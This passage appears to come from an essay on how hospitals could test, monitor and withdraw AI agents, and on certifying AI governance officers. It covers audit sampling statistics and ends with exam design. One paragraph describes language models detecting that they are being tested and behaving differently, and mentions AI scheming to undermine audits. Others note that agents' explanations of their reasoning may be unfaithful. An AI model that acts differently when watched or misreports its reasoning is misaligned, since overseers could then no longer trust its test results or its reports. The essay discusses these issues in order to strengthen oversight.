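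The second task is to judge the vendor's evidence, which its safety case should set out in order. Doctors already learn to ask whom a study covered and who counted the results, and almost the same questions apply here. Suppose a vendor reports that its agent sorted 5,000 messages with 99.5% accuracy. If 25 of the messages described emergencies, the agent could have missed all 25 and still got that score. Unlike a drug, the agent may also have changed since its trial. The officer should also be wary of ready-made measuring tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could lead to harm.

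The third task is to design tests for this particular hospital. Relying on the vendor isn't enough, as the consultant Charles Cresson Wood points out in a 2025 article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff. Factories have long used sampling statistics to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. The same arithmetic applies to an agent, but an agent can easily violate the assumptions behind it.

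Setting permissions is the most familiar task. Computer security has a rule called least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs, and it works for AI agents too. An agent that can't cancel scans can't cancel the wrong one. (It may still talk a receptionist into doing so.)

The physicians who missed errors in AI-drafted replies showed that human checks are harder to get right. Airport security tests its screeners with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An officer could similarly slip faulty drafts into the nurses' queue, and stop any that a nurse approved from reaching patients. That would measure how many errors the nurses catch, though nobody has settled how many is enough.

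Factories monitor production with control charts, which plot a count every day and mark the range in which it normally varies. When a point falls outside the range, someone looks for a cause. An officer could chart how often nurses rewrite the agent's drafts. But rewrites might fall because the drafts had improved or because the nurses had stopped reading them, so the officer would also need to review a random sample of drafts.

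Some incidents will happen anyway. Accident investigators preserve the evidence, build a timeline and look for the conditions that made a mistake likely, instead of looking only at the last person who acted. This works well for the human side of an AI incident, such as the warnings that never reached the right people at OpenAI, but less well for the model. Investigators can ask a nurse why she approved a draft, but an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what produced its answer, and it may reply differently to the same message. Wood recommends more logging to make up for this.

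Finally, the officer has to decide when to withdraw the agent. Medical researchers often agree in advance on results that would make them stop a trial, so that nobody has to invent the rule under pressure. A hospital could do the same by deciding, for example, that every message will go back to the nurses after two missed emergencies in a week. It would also need to practise the switch, as hospitals do for failures of their records systems. Many organizations seem unprepared to withdraw an AI system. MSP Channel's *ISACA launches AAIR certification for AI risk and governance* reports that 59% of respondents to a 2026 ISACA poll were unsure whether their organization could shut one down during a security incident.

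### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the officer gives the agent 300 test tasks and a clinician finds no serious error in the results. The agent may still make errors. If it gets a proportion *p* of its tasks seriously wrong, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The officer wants the highest error rate at which a run that lucky would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

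Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

If the agent at a large hospital does 10,000 tasks a day, counting bookings and reminders as well as messages, an error rate of 1% would mean 100 serious errors a day. The real number may be much lower, but 300 clean tests can't rule out 100 a day. An agent that made 50 serious errors a day would still get through 300 tests without one more than a fifth of the time. The officer would need 30,000 clean tests to get the upper bound down to one error a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 500 hours.

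The officer can do much better by choosing the tests carefully. Suppose 2,000 of the daily tasks are patients' messages, and one message in 200 describes an emergency, so there are ten emergencies a day. A random 300 messages would contain only one or two emergencies, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the agent recognizes them. If the officer instead took 300 emergency messages from old records and the agent recognized all of them, the agent would probably miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, or at most about one every ten days. Knowing this, a hospital might still find the rate unacceptable.

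These figures depend on several assumptions, and any of them can fail.

The tests have to resemble real use. If all the test messages are in English and a tenth of the agent's real tasks involve other languages, the tests don't measure its errors on that tenth. It could get all 1,000 of those tasks wrong every day. One remedy is to have the agent draft replies to live messages in the background for a few weeks while staff answer them as usual, and then compare its drafts with the staff's replies.

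The tests also have to be independent. An officer might write 30 messages and have a chatbot reword each one ten ways. If the agent treats all ten versions of a message alike, the officer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises to about 10%, or 1,000 errors a day. Errors in real use can also cluster. An average of 100 a day could mean 3,000 on one day a month and none on the others, which would be much harder for the staff to catch and correct.

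The reviewer has to notice the errors. If the reviewer caught only 35% of them, finding none in 300 tests would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 3%. Among the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies, no more than 35% caught any given error. Someone marking a test probably pays more attention than a doctor clearing an inbox, but the officer should plant a few known errors to see how many the reviewer catches.

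A harder problem is that language models can often detect a test, perhaps because the patient has an invented name or no medical history. The results then show only how the agent behaves when tested, and running 3,000 tests instead of 300 doesn't help. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and a few months have now passed. A hospital's booking agent has no obvious reason to scheme, but it may run on a general model whose behavior the hospital knows little about. Background testing on live messages removes most of the clues, unless the agent can detect that nobody sends its drafts.

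Finally, the agent has to stay the same. If the vendor updates it without telling the hospital, the 300 clean results are from a version the hospital no longer has. Brundage and colleagues report that new techniques may detect significant changes to a model from outside, but researchers don't yet understand the techniques' limits. Researchers have done little work on detecting other changes, such as new standing instructions to the model.

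The officer can catch some of these changes by sending the agent 20 fresh test messages every morning. If five of them concern chest pain and an update makes the agent mishandle half of such messages, the first test has a 97% chance of revealing it. But if an update raises the overall error rate to 2%, the agent will still handle all 20 messages correctly on about two mornings in three. Small changes would take a week or more to show up, so the hospital also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce them.

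### What the certificates test

Several organizations already certify people in AI governance. The best known may be the IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals. Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study for an exam that covers the basics of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. In one sample question, candidates choose which three of five measures to track once a model is in use. They could answer correctly without knowing how many messages to sample.

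ISACA has separate certificates in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. It plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). The audit exam is the closest to the officer's job. AI operations account for 46% of the marks, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, and include testing techniques, supervising an AI system's output, managing changes and responding to incidents. The exam also covers vendors and taking systems out of use. Someone who passed it would probably know what a hospital's officer should do.

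An officer could know this and still not be able to do it. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must have an existing audit qualification, pass the exam and accept a code of ethics, but they don't have to submit any work on a real AI system. Candidates for the risk certificate also need experience in IT risk or advisory work, according to Training Industry, but they could have gained it at a bank before anyone there used an AI agent.

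The IAPP also published a skills framework on 30 September 2026. According to Casovan, in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the IAPP drew on four years of its own surveys and on job advertisements from January to July 2026. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. This is a good way to find out what employers ask for, but they may be asking for the wrong things. Casovan says the field's rules are "still in flux" and the market must mature before the IAPP can match its job profiles to a formal standard of competence.

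| Credential or framework | What it consists of | Practical assessment on a real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP AI governance certificate | Three-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies | None |
| ISACA AI audit certificate | 90 questions, for people with an audit qualification | None |
| ISACA AI risk certificate | 90 questions, for people with relevant experience and one of 25 other certificates | None listed, though candidates must prove their experience |
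| IAPP skills framework | Descriptions of jobs, tasks and skills | Not applicable, because it doesn't examine anyone |

SFIA, the organization behind a framework of digital skills, argues that AI governance and assurance don't have to be an entirely new profession, because existing descriptions of risk management and quality assurance already cover much of the work. Its *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches a set of European AI job profiles to that framework. The seven tasks partly support SFIA's view, since nearly every method came from another field, but few people have learned all of those methods. An IT auditor may know nothing about triage, and a nurse may never have heard of the rule of three.

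### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government's 2025 roadmap is mainly about outside firms that check AI systems, but employees of the organizations that use those systems need many of the same skills. The government considered certifying the firms' methods or accrediting the firms themselves, but decided to start with the people who do the checking.

The UK government said that immediately creating a regulated professional body "may be premature." Certificates existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government also worried that certifying particular methods could suggest a consensus that didn't exist. A licensing exam would carry the same risk.

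For the roadmap, the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that every AI auditing role required knowledge of risks, regulation and the sector in which an organization used the AI. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because relevant courses were expensive and had little practical value. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* said, "There's no university course for this."

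In June 2026 the British government set up a consortium led by the British Computer Society (BCS). It will run for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a description of the information that different kinds of checks require. The consortium must also consider whether people should be certified or registered, and how in-house work should relate to outside checks. If it keeps to its schedule, Britain will have an agreed description of the job by the summer of 2027, but probably not an exam.

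The IAPP would rather build the AI profession before the law requires one. In an earlier article, it argued that privacy law had created a sudden demand for qualified officers, and that organizations spent years catching up because nobody had trained enough of them. This is sensible advice about training, but the IAPP wrote in the same article that privacy was already growing thanks to "decades of consensus on common principles," which AI safety officers don't have. The IAPP also sells training and exams, so it would gain from an early start.

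### When knowledge goes out of date

Critics of licensing can fairly say that an officer who passed an exam in 2024 learned about systems that hardly anyone uses now. Certifying bodies face this pressure too. *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that ISACA is updating its certificates and training more quickly because of AI. When the IAPP first published its exam outline, it expected to review the outline every six months.

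The IAPP's exam has changed fairly slowly. *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* says that 10% to 15% of each version usually changes per year. If the IAPP replaced questions at random, half of them would remain after four to seven years. The underlying knowledge is probably fairly stable, and the exam probably also lags behind the field, because it leans towards law and general principles, which age more slowly than facts about models.

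Current renewal rules don't ensure that certified auditors keep their knowledge of AI up to date. ISACA requires holders of its AI audit certificate to complete ten hours of AI education a year, but doesn't test them again. Candidates may also wait up to five years after passing the exam before they apply for the certificate, and the education requirement begins only in the calendar year after they receive it. Someone could pass in December 2026 and become certified in late 2031 without having to study AI in between, unless their older audit qualification required it.

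Sector-specific endorsements would help because knowledge of a sector stays useful when the AI models change. A heart attack produces the same symptoms whichever model is in use. An officer with a hospital endorsement would learn triage, medical records and what happens on a ward at night, while one at a bank would learn about fraud and lending law. The IAPP's AI certificate has no such specialties, although the IAPP's main privacy certificate comes in five regional versions. But endorsements would make it harder for officers to change sectors, and a small profession divided into ten specialties might have too few people in each.

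Officers would need frequent re-examination because some of their knowledge goes out of date, and a practical exam would test them better than another multiple-choice test. Airline pilots regularly have to show in a simulator that they can still handle an emergency. An AI officer could likewise spend half a day with an unfamiliar agent in which the examiners had hidden several faults, such as an update that made it ignore mentions of chest pain in Spanish messages. The examiners would count the faults the officer found and check whether the officer shut down more of the agent than necessary.

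This kind of exam also avoids some of the disagreement about methods. Experts who disagree about whether to send the agent 20 messages or 2,000 can still agree on whether a candidate found the fault. The exam wouldn't be impossibly expensive. If an examiner could assess four officers a day, testing one from each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals every year would take about seven full-time examiners. But the examiners would need new faults every year, because candidates would soon share the old ones, and they could only include faults they had thought of.

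Supervised practice keeps up with the technology more easily, because a trainee works on whatever the hospital is using. Over a year, the trainee would probably see several vendor updates, some false alarms and perhaps one real incident. The United States lets radiation safety officers qualify this way under serving officers, but the first AI officers would have no one to supervise them. A state could start by pairing people from different fields, such as a clinician who knows how patients come to harm and an engineer who has tested safety-critical software. England's clinical safety officers could help with hazard logs, although their own training takes only a day or two. Trainees also pick up their supervisors' bad habits, so a year's practice works best if it ends with an outside practical exam.

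### What an exam could cover now

An examining board could already ask candidates to work out how many errors a day could still occur after 300 clean tests, which has a right answer if the board states the assumptions. It could give them a plan for an inbox agent and mark them on the hazards they miss, or give them a list of permissions and ask which ones the agent doesn't need. It could also ask them to find the flaw in a vendor's claim of 99.5% accuracy, write a rule for stopping the agent, or reconstruct an incident from logs. A nurse with no background in computing could probably learn most of this in a few weeks, but she would need much longer to do it well.

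The board couldn't yet set fair questions on how to prove that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests, how to detect every silent update from outside, or how to tell whether an agent's explanation of a mistake is true, because these are still research problems. There is also no agreed answer to how many missed emergencies a hospital should tolerate. The hospital could learn from more research how often its agent misses them, but someone would still have to weigh that against how often tired nurses miss them and how long patients wait without the agent.

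An exam can still test whether candidates know where these limits are. The board might describe an agent that passed every test and then behaved strangely with real patients, and ask what the officer should conclude from the test results. A candidate who confidently names the cause should lose marks. A better answer would be that nobody knows the cause yet, and that until somebody does, a nurse should read every reply before it goes out.
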